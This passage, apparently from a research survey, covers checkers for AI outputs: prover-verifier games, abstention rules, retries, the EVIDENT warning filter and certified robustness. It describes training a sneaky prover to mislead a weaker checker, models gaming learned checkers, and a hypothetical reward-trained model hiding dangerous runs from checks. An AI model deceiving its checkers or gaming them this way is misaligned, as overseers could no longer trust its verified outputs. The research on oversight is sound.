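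In a second experiment, closer to real use, Hammond and Adam-Day took correct Python programs and had a model insert a subtle bug into some of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the checker. After eight rounds of training, the checker's accuracy was about 11% higher when it could question the prover than when it trained alone.

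The checker that trained alone rejected too many programs at the start. Training made this worse because the system kept only the examples that the checker had judged correctly. Most of those were rejections, so it learned to reject more. Replacing some of its decisions with the true label largely fixed this. A learned checker can therefore lose coverage through its own training, even if the model it checks never changes.

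Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that the game trains a strong model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that might also work on people.

#### Questions with a known chance of exposing an error

Zhang and colleagues count an answer as evidence only if the question has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover replies. Suppose a model outputs *C* as the product of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. A reviewer can choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times *r*. This takes far less work than multiplying the tables, and a wrong *C* passes with probability at most one half. If *C* must pass this check for five independently chosen random columns, the chance of accepting a wrong *C* is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%.

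Longer reviews give a human reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If the reviewer does each calculation correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all five rounds about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejects a claim as soon as a check fails or when the allowed rounds run out, and rejections of the second kind are really abstentions.

Only some claims allow a test like this. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, a single random check finds the problem 1 time in 20. Getting the risk of missing it below 5% would take 59 independent random checks, while checking every requirement would take only 20.

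### Turning a score into a verdict

A learned checker usually produces a score, which two thresholds can turn into three verdicts. The checker accepts an output above the upper threshold, refutes one below the lower threshold and abstains in between. Setting these thresholds would take some care for Kirchner and colleagues' checker. It was trained mainly by comparing solutions to the same problem, so a score of 1.5 on one problem may not mean the same as 1.5 on another.

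Suppose a developer tests a checker on 500 correct and 500 incorrect solutions, and sets the upper threshold so that the checker accepts 300 correct solutions and 3 incorrect ones. Its coverage of correct solutions is 60%, and 1% of the solutions it accepts are wrong. These figures hold for solutions like those in the test. Suppose a model then makes 100 wrong attempts at a problem it can't solve. If each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of acceptance (3 in 500, as in the test), the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 45%. Training the model against the threshold can make false acceptances even more likely.

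Kirchner and colleagues deliberately let this happen. They rewarded a prover only for the checker's score and continued training until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Adding the resulting solutions to the next checker's training data generally delayed the collapse, though with one size of checker some of the gain later disappeared.

Other methods convert a model's scores into evidence with stated error rates. Zhang and colleagues point out that those rates depend on how well the reference data represent the cases the checker will evaluate. A developer who trains a model against a threshold would therefore have to measure the error rate repeatedly, using new labels for the current model's outputs.

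### Limiting wrongful acceptances first

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so its bounds on the checker's mistakes hold even if a model chooses its outputs in response to the checker's verdicts. The checker examines a solution one step at a time, and afterwards an expert reveals the first wrong step, if there is one. The checker starts with a set of candidate rules for judging steps, one of which must agree perfectly with the expert, and discards candidates as they turn out to be wrong. The developer sets a limit on wrongful acceptances over the checker's lifetime, and the algorithm minimises total mistakes within that limit.

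For a million candidate rules, their formula gives these upper bounds:

| Wrongful acceptances allowed | Mistakes of both kinds, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

A checker that must never accept a wrong step can accept only steps that all the remaining candidates accept, and each wrongful rejection may eliminate just one candidate. If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the checker can follow the majority of the candidates, and every mistake eliminates at least half of them. As an extreme case, suppose exactly one of a million possible solutions is wrong. A checker that must never accept it may have to reject almost all the solutions before it can identify the wrong one. A checker that is allowed one wrong acceptance can accept every solution until it makes that mistake, and will make no others.

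The trained checker can then make a weak model more reliable. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and a solution has ten steps. On its own, it gets about 1 solution in 1,000 right. With a perfect checker and up to ten attempts at each step, it gets about 99% right. If no attempt at a step passes, the system outputs "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that the rate of wrong solutions depends only on the steps the checker wrongly accepts, while the steps it wrongly rejects mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers.

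The checker has to train on cases that its own verdicts cause. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that behaves normally until the checker rejects a correct step, and then often proposes a particular bad step. A checker trained only on a perfect checker's decisions would never see that bad step, because a perfect checker never rejects a correct one. Kirchner and colleagues' rounds are similar, since each new checker trains on solutions written to convince the earlier ones.

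The limit on wrongful acceptances holds only while the expert keeps correcting the checker. Once a developer freezes the checker and uses it without the expert, its error rates hold for the model it was trained with. They still hold if that model reacts to rejections, but if the model keeps learning, the developer has to retrain the checker.

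## What should happen when the checker abstains?

When a checker abstains outside training, the people who want to use the output can throw it away, ask for another, run a slower checker, fall back on something safe, or read the output themselves. The best choice depends on how likely the output is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When is it worth declining?

Selective prediction studies this choice for systems that answer some cases and decline the rest. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for declining. Suppose that using a wrong output costs *E*, declining costs *D*, and using a right output costs nothing. If the chance of error is *p*, using the output costs *p* × *E* on average, so declining is cheaper whenever

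*p* > *D* / *E*

For example, if reading a program takes one hour and a bug that reaches users takes 50 hours to fix, it is worth reading every program with more than a 2% chance of a bug.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold *p* is on, not its exact value. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule performs poorly when the estimates of *p* are far off. The costs can be just as hard to estimate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of putting a price on switching off an autopilot.

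A designer can use a risk-coverage curve without assigning numerical penalties to errors and abstentions. The curve plots the error rate among accepted cases (risk) against the share of cases accepted (coverage). The designer can either set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both approaches.

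Geifman and El-Yaniv add a guarantee to the first version. They run a trained image classifier on labelled images it was not trained on, sort the images by the classifier's confidence, and search for a confidence threshold above which the true error rate is below a chosen target with 99.9% probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered every image. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong, and with a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

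Such guarantees need a lot of labelled data when the target is strict. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the risk is below 1% takes at least 688 accepted examples with no mistakes, even for one threshold chosen in advance. These guarantees also assume that later cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied learned systems that make no errors on the cases they answer. Their method answers only when all the candidate rules that fit the examples agree, as does Balcan and colleagues' checker that must never accept a wrong step. If the true rule is among the candidates, the method never errs, and they proved that no other error-free method can answer more cases. The share of cases it answers approaches 100% as examples accumulate if the list of candidates is finite, but with an infinite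 list, such as every possible straight boundary between two classes, it may have to decline everything in the worst case.

A sound program checker never accepts a wrong output, and it needs no labelled examples to guarantee this. A developer still has to estimate how many of the outputs that the checker did not accept are wrong.

### What a sound checker leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 900 are correct, and a sound checker accepts 70% of the correct ones and abstains on everything else. It accepts 630 programs. The remaining 370 include all 100 wrong ones, so 27% of them are wrong. If the checker instead accepts 95% of the correct programs, only 145 programs remain, and 69% of them are wrong.

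In general, if a share *a* of all outputs is correct and the checker's coverage is *c*, the share of wrong outputs among the abstentions is

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* × *c*)

| Coverage | Programs left | Wrong programs among them | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 70% | 370 | 100 | 27% |
| 95% | 145 | 100 | 69% |
| 99% | 109 | 100 | 92% |

With higher coverage, an abstention is a stronger sign that a program is wrong, and reviewers have fewer programs to read, but every wrong program stays in the queue. If reviewers miss one wrong program in five, 20 of the 100 wrong programs get through at every level of coverage, unless the reviewers use the time they save to read more carefully.

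How likely a program is to be wrong when the checker abstains also depends on how often the model is correct and whether the checker can refute wrong programs. If 980 of the 1,000 programs are correct, a checker with 95% coverage abstains on 69, of which 29% are wrong, close to the rate for the weaker checker in the first example. If the checker with 70% coverage can also refute 60 of the 100 wrong programs, it abstains on 310, of which only 13% are wrong.

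Chow's rule shows when higher coverage is worth having. Suppose that reviewing a program counts as a loss of 1, that using a wrong one counts as a loss of 5, and that reviewers catch every error. Reviewing a program is then worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is above 20%. Without a checker, each of the 1,000 programs has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the best policy is to use them all unread, for a total loss of 500. With 70% coverage, the checker abstains on 370 programs, and their error rate is above 20%. Reviewing them reduces the total loss to 370, and 95% coverage reduces it to 145.

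With coverage below about 56%, however, the checker doesn't reduce the cost. At 50%, 550 programs remain and 18% of them are wrong. Reviewing them would cost 550 and using them unread would still cost 500, so the checker's verdicts don't change the decision. With these costs, training a model to raise coverage from 20% to 50% would have no practical benefit, while raising it from 50% to 80% would cut the cost from 500 to 280.

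### Discarding the output

Discarding every undecided output keeps the wrong ones out of use, but it also discards correct ones. In the example, it discards 270 correct programs at 70% coverage and 45 at 95%.

Withholding the outputs that a checker doesn't accept can do more harm than good when nothing replaces them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed an AI agent's repairs to real software problems, with a language model as the checker. With one attempt per problem, submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the problems, while submitting only those the checker scored above 0.5 solved 25.1%. This comparison counts a missing repair as no better than a wrong one. It may therefore understate the checker's value, since a maintainer might well prefer no repair to a bad one.

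### Trying again

Many systems ask the model for another output and stop at the first one the checker accepts. Let *s* be the chance that the checker accepts a given attempt, and *g* the chance that the attempt is both accepted and correct. If attempts at a task are independent, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending with a correct output after *N* attempts is

(*g* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

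The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor does not depend on *N*, so it sets a ceiling. If the checker is sound, every accepted output is correct, so *g* equals *s* and the ceiling is 100%.

Suppose a model solves a hard task on 5% of its attempts. Two checkers each accept 70% of correct outputs, but one of them also accepts 5% of wrong outputs.

| Attempts allowed | Sound checker: ends with a correct output | Unsound checker: ends with a correct output | Unsound checker: ends with a wrong output |
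|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 16 | 43% | 32% | 43% |
| 100 | 97% | 42% | 58% |

If a model keeps retrying a task it can never solve, a sound checker will keep abstaining, but an unsound one will eventually accept a wrong output. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found this effect in a simulation that replayed stored answers to hard problems. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, a checker that accepted 5% of wrong answers ended up accepting a wrong answer to most of the problems the model could never solve.

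Bae compared ways to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Favouring problems that a related model had already solved raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. This gain stayed almost the same or grew when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, but nearly disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong ones.

Ordinary software tests have the same weakness as the unsound checker. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming tasks until a program passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with a larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The share of passing programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks early and later attempts went to hard ones. When the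 penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

Better models don't necessarily make weak tests safer. GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs than Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but Iyengar found that the basic tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's.

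#### When retries stop helping

Stroebl and colleagues note that a proof checker avoids the ceiling, and that when it fails to accept a correct output, a user can generate more attempts. That works only if a later attempt has a real chance of acceptance. Coverage of 70% could mean that the checker accepts each correct program independently with a probability of 70%, so that it would accept at least one of three correct attempts 97% of the time. It could also mean that the checker accepts every correct program on 70% of tasks and none on the other 30%, where retrying would not help.

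*VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write checkers for agents' tasks, found a pattern close to the second case. Checkers that rejected every output for their task produced 88% to 96% of all wrongful rejections. Many of these checkers were probably broken, so the figures may not apply to a well-built program analyser. But an analyser that cannot follow a certain kind of loop will also abstain on every solution that uses one, so a retry is more useful if the model changes the form of the program, for example by using the checker's message about what it could not prove.

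Repeated failures are also evidence that a task is too hard to solve. Bae points out that another attempt is most valuable for tasks of intermediate difficulty, so abandoning the hardest tasks can be better than giving them the most attempts.

Even with a sound checker, unlimited retries can do harm if the specification is weak. If each attempt has some chance of producing a wrong program that passes, like the constant 0 that Dafny accepted for Tan's cowbell puzzle, the ceiling falls below 100% again. The same formula applies, but *g* now counts only the programs that do what people wanted.

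### Running a second checker

Running a slower sound checker on the outputs the first checker abstained on raises coverage without letting any wrong output through. If 270 of the 370 programs left over are correct and the slower checker accepts half of those, 235 programs remain, of which 100 (43%) are wrong.

An unsound second checker can clear more outputs, but its acceptances will be less reliable here than its record on ordinary outputs suggests. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If it checked all 1,000 programs, it would accept 820, of which 1.2% would be wrong. If it checked only the 370 that the first checker left undecided, it would accept 253, of which 4% would be wrong, because the first checker has already accepted most of the correct programs. Its error rates may also be higher on programs that were difficult for the first checker. A developer should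 therefore test it on undecided outputs.

Asking several language models instead of one may not help either. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight models. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen models, instead of using one call, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls helped, raising the share of questions solved by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

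### Using a default or asking a person

A safe default is the only response that needs no further work when the checker abstains, so it suits systems that have to act immediately. But it has to be prepared in advance, like the fail-safe plan that the planner in a self-driving car prepares.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that sending undecided cases to a person can still save time if there are few of them. But the person must be available and have time to understand the case. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a car that hands control to its driver when it can't determine how to respond, and note that the driver might be asleep.

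Some cases need a person because the computer doesn't have the missing information. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave language models 108 tax cases with contradictory facts, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases seldom declined to answer. They gave the answer to the original case, before the contradiction was added, 63% to 76% of the time. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

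Sadowski and Chudziak then made each system decline whenever this check reported a conflict. Across six models, the systems now declined 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. The check is learned and misses many of the contradictions. Still, it directs the abstention to someone who can resolve it. The couple can say how they file if asked, whereas another attempt or a slower checker can't determine this.

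### Clearing false alarms without hiding bugs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that combines several of these responses. It handles bug-finding tools' warnings, most of which are false alarms. Removing a warning amounts to accepting the code, because it implies that no run of the program can trigger the reported error.

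One of their examples, from an Android sound driver, shows how easily a reader can get this wrong. In simplified form:

```
if count > 16: stop with an error
n = count
for i from 1 to n - 1:
    items[i] = next value
```

The loop can write past the end of `items`, which has 16 places numbered 0 to 15, even though the test seems to prevent this. `count` is a 64-bit number that may be negative, while `n` has only 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the test and becomes 17 when the program stores it in `n`, so the loop writes to place 16. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model had both dismissed this warning.

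A sound analyser could find the error, but analysing a whole kernel driver precisely is too expensive. EVIDENT therefore has a language model prepare a smaller problem:

1. The model reads the warning and the surrounding code. It writes a small C program that sets up the necessary data and calls the relevant part of the driver.
2. Automatic checks look for three kinds of mistake in the small program: limiting an input to fewer values than its type allows, never reaching the suspect operation, and bypassing part of the route that the warning describes. If a check fails, the model gets a limited number of chances to repair the program.
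3. Eva, a sound analyser based on abstract interpretation, examines the small program. It starts with a quick analysis and then spends up to 15 minutes on a more precise one. If the precise analysis runs out of time, the quick result stands.
4. EVIDENT removes the warning only if the small program passes the checks and Eva rules out the error. In every other case, the warning stays for a person to read.

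In the sound driver, a model might assume that `count` lies between 0 and 16, which is true in normal use. Eva would then correctly find no error in the small program, and the real bug would stay hidden, which the check on inputs is meant to prevent.

#### How much it removed

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with the earlier filter BugLens and the coding agent Codex. In both, the language model makes the final decision. Each result is the majority outcome of three runs.

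| Model | Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Bugs removed (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |

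EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the bugs. With GPT-5.5, letting the model decide was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall but missed 27.5% to 45.0% of the bugs.

Overall accuracy is misleading because it counts a needless review and a hidden bug as equally bad. With GPT-5.5, BugLens leaves 59 warnings to review and EVIDENT leaves 98. BugLens therefore saves 39 reviews but hides 14 bugs, which is worthwhile only if a hidden bug does less harm than having to review roughly three more warnings. In kernel code that an attacker can reach, a hidden bug surely does far more harm than that.

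The 98 warnings that EVIDENT leaves also fit the earlier formula. Of these, 41% are real bugs, up from 20% at the start, so each remaining warning deserves more attention than before.

EVIDENT keeps unresolved warnings. If it had treated them as safe, it would have hidden six bugs across the three weaker models (counting a bug once for each model). These bugs were unresolved because the model never wrote an acceptable small program.

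#### Which parts mattered

Li and colleagues also removed some of the restrictions, using GPT-5.5 throughout:

| Version | False alarms removed | Bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses input values, no checks on the small program | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs take their full range, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full range and checks, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| Full EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

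Most of the protection came from the rule about inputs. The third row is the most surprising, because the model was given Eva's results and still did worse than Eva alone on both counts. In three of its four misses, it made mistakes about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it dismissed an alarm from Eva.

Of the 58 false alarms that remained with GPT-5.5, 22 involved imprecision in Eva. The others mostly came from the small programs, which often used simplified stand-ins for functions that the driver calls (21 cases) or left out a test that the driver's callers perform (9). A model that wrote these programs more completely could probably avoid some of the false alarms without any change to Eva.

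#### What Eva does not see

Eva's result is sound for the small program but not for the original driver. The three checks look for known kinds of mistake but don't prove that the small program reproduces every run that triggers the error in the driver. The small program therefore belongs to the trusted base, even though a language model wrote it.

The test results can't rule out occasional misses. None of the 40 bugs was removed, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of them came from two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues also assume that the model is trying to do the task properly. A model trained with a reward for each warning it cleared could learn to leave out dangerous runs in ways that the three checks do not cover.

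## What does coverage cost in capability?

A model that writes for a checker may pay for it in four ways:

- *Fewer correct answers.* Training for form may leave the model worse at the task itself.
- *Fewer things it can express.* The checker may be unable to follow some correct programs or plans in any form the model can find. This loss was large for the agents that had to keep to data-flow policies.
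- *Slower or longer outputs.* Run-time checks take time, and annotations and explanations have to be written.
- *Extra computation for proofs.* Somebody has to find and check them, although AI has made this much quicker in mathematics.

### When is a less accurate model worth having?

With a sound checker, the share of outputs that end up certified is accuracy times coverage. Suppose training lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 88% but raises coverage from 70% to 95%. For every 1,000 programs, the results are:

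| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 880 |
| Correct and certified | 630 | 836 |
| Correct but undecided | 270 | 44 |
| Wrong | 100 | 120 |

The number of certified programs rises as long as the new accuracy is above

old accuracy × old coverage / new coverage = 90% × 70 / 95 = 66%

So accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points before the model produced fewer certified programs than it did at the start.

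If users discard everything the checker does not accept, the certified programs are all they get, and the training gives them 206 more. If they would run every program unread anyway, the verdicts change nothing and the training costs them 20 correct programs. Many users are somewhere in between. Suppose a correct but undecided program is worth a fraction *v* of a certified one, because someone has to read it first. The training is then worthwhile if

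836 + 44*v* > 630 + 270*v*

which holds whenever *v* is below 0.91. This leaves out the harm from wrong programs. Reviewers would have 164 undecided programs to read instead of 370, but if they miss one wrong program in five, 24 would get through instead of 20.

The rule also treats all correct programs as equally valuable. If the 20 lost programs solved problems nobody else could, they might be worth more than 206 extra certificates for routine code.

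Higher coverage can also offset longer outputs. If attempts are independent and the model retries until the checker accepts, it needs an average of 1.59 attempts per certified program before training and 1.20 afterwards. Each attempt could therefore be about a third longer without increasing the total output per certified program.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found is a loss of correct answers. Their helpful prover solved about 60% of the school mathematics problems, while the prover trained only for correct answers solved about 80%, according to Kim and Lee in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The helpful prover therefore solved about a quarter fewer problems.

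By the rule above, readers could still confirm more answers from the legible prover if they accepted a share of its correct solutions at least a third larger than the share they accepted from the other prover. For example, if they accepted 95% of the legible prover's correct solutions, they would have to accept less than about 71% of the other's. The main human results don't show whether this happened, because they measure the reviewers' accuracy on right and wrong solutions together.

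Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their figure is too pessimistic. The prover had to reason and explain in the same text, so any training for readability also affected its reasoning. Using one model for both the helpful and sneaky roles may have hurt too, since the helpful role's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. Stopping the other prover's training earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, would also have made the gap smaller. They suggest letting one model solve the problem however works best and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

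#### Solving first, translating afterwards

Kim and Lee built a version of this. They train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it also sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A smaller model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as in the ordinary game.

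They prove that if the checker commits to its strategy first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the checker accepts every correct translation and would not accept any incorrect solution. Unlike in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, the solver may be wrong on some problems. When it is wrong, the translator's task is to present the wrong answer, and the checker's is to reject it.

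An overly convincing translator might make the solver's mistakes look plausible. Kim and Lee's training reward discourages this. When the solver is right, a more convincing translation gets a higher reward. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average is penalized in proportion to its score, but one that scores below average is penalized even more, so the translator does best by being only slightly more convincing than usual.

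The results on 1,024 new school mathematics problems were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. However, the system now needs more computation because it writes two solutions, each up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) long.

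The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably overstates what the translator contributes. The model in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would let that model reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game also differed from Kirchner and colleagues' in its models, loss function and prompts. It stopped after four rounds because the sneaky role could no longer catch up. The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, and the checker was Qwen2-1.5B.

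It is also unclear how much easier the translations are to check, since Kim and Lee did not test them on people. In one discouraging example, a librarian records 42 borrowed books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator wrote out the sum, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave 42 and 126 and then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and answered 126. Readers can tell which of the last two solutions is correct only by doing the addition themselves.

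Ma and colleagues' proof specialist divides the work in a similar way, but with an exact checker.

### Training a network so that intervals can prove it robust

Researchers have measured how much capability is lost in exchange for coverage most directly in image classifiers. Changing a picture's colours too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network label it differently. The specification for each picture requires the network to give the right label to every version in which no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, has changed by more than a fixed radius.

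A checker can test this with the interval analysis described earlier. It replaces every colour value with an interval and follows the intervals through the network's layers. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other label, the network is robust on that picture. Otherwise the checker abstains.

Certified training penalises the network for the worst scores that these intervals allow, so the network learns to keep the intervals narrow. Adversarial training instead uses the worst picture that an attack can find, which makes a network resist attacks but does little to make that resistance provable.

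*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines the two by training a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on attacked pictures while keeping the network's own intervals narrow. The teacher has the same architecture, so comparing the two networks nearly isolates the capability lost to coverage. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The last column is the share of pictures for which a strong checker proved the right label within 1,000 seconds.

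| Radius | Network | Right label on unchanged pictures | Survives attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2 | Certified training | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8 | Certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The network isn't robust on a picture if an attack succeeds, so the share of pictures that survive attacks is an upper limit on the share that meet the specification. Dividing the certified share by this upper limit shows that coverage is at least 95% at the smaller radius and at least 98% at the larger one. The network, not the checker, is therefore responsible for nearly all the remaining failures.

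Gaining this coverage lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 percentage points at the smaller radius and 19.9 at the larger one. The teacher is therefore better for tasks that don't need proof, such as sorting holiday photographs, but it offers almost no proof to someone who needs it.

The teacher's "about 0%" is a rough estimate because Melis and colleagues tried the checker on only ten pictures for each teacher, and it proved none. If those ten were typical, the true share could be as high as about 26%.

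#### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Some of the loss in earlier studies came from poor tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically tuned several methods and plotted the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. At radius 2, tuning raised an older method, CROWN-IBP, from 71.5% ordinary and 54.0% certified accuracy to 76.8% and 59.9%. Since both figures rose, the old settings had not forced a trade-off between them. A newer method, SABR, reached 82.0% and 64.1%, which is 2.8 points more ordinary accuracy and 1.0 point less certified accuracy than Melis and colleagues' network.

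Progress has stalled at radius 8, where the basic interval method, properly tuned, certified 35.4% of pictures, about as many as the newer methods. All these figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of using the test pictures to choose settings. When they used separate pictures, the results were worse in almost every case.

Training a network too hard to be provable can lower both its ordinary and its certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the interval penalty on another set of photographs, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed. Training with more precise checkers also tends to work less well than training with plain intervals, apparently because the optimisation is harder. The best recent methods therefore train with a mixture that guarantees nothing and use a sound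 checker afterwards.

More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change as their inputs change, cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Robustness takes a lot of compute even without proofs. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without certification is 74%, reached after more than 10²¹ training operations, and a fitted trend suggests that getting close to a ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

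The results also depend on the network's design. SortNet, a specialised network of the kind that survey covers, certifies 40.4% of pictures at radius 8, more than Melis and colleagues' network, but only 56.9% at radius 2. Until recently, the choice of design was limited. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, points out that interval methods and their relatives handled few kinds of network beyond those built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0.

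Checking the results also takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to check the SABR networks at radius 2 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours without changing the curve of best results.

#### What the theorems allow

Checking with intervals does not limit which continuous functions a network can approximate. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose outputs are within that tolerance of the function's and whose computed intervals are within it of the function's true output ranges. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the idea to the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

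This is consistent with Bruni and colleagues' finding that some functions have no precise program. Their argument relied on programs that can run forever, whereas the networks here always finish. Baader and colleagues also require only an approximation.

Perfect precision remains out of reach, as Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). Consider a small network that computes

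*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

Its output is 0 at *x* = −1 and at *x* = 1, and positive in between. For *x* in [−0.5, 0.5], the true output is between 0.5 and 1. The analysis gives each of the two "max" terms the interval [0, 0.5], but it doesn't account for the fact that they can't both be large at once. It subtracts both intervals from 1 and gets [0, 1], so it cannot rule out an output of 0.

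They prove that this problem never goes away completely. If a ReLU network gives the same output for several different inputs, there is a box strictly smaller than the one enclosing those inputs for which the analysis still includes that output. A better network could shrink the affected region, perhaps until the analysis failed only on boxes nearly as wide as [−1, 1], but could not remove it. Classifiers can hardly avoid giving different inputs the same output, since their purpose is to treat many different pictures alike.

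Neither theorem implies a loss of 9.5 points, or of any particular size. Baader and colleagues' proof constructs the network explicitly, but it provides no training method and doesn't establish how large the network must be or how hard it is to find by ordinary training. The measured loss therefore seems to come mostly from network size, data and training, although years of work at radius 8 have not eliminated it. These experiments used small networks and small images, so they provide little evidence of how much capability a language model would lose by writing provable code.

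### When an alert contradicts the task

A model can also lose correct answers by following a checker's advice when that advice is wrong for the task. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep, a tool that flags suspicious code patterns, after every line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, their system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. They instructed the model to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task.

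The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models tested, depended on the tasks. RiskyPy consists of tasks whose solutions tend to trigger alerts. In BaxBench, the model writes web servers, which the researchers then attack.

| | RiskyPy, without → with alerts | BaxBench, without → with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Program works | 96.3% → 82.2% | 65.9% → 48.0% |
| Works and is secure | 52.5% → 64.4% | 38.9% → 28.6% |
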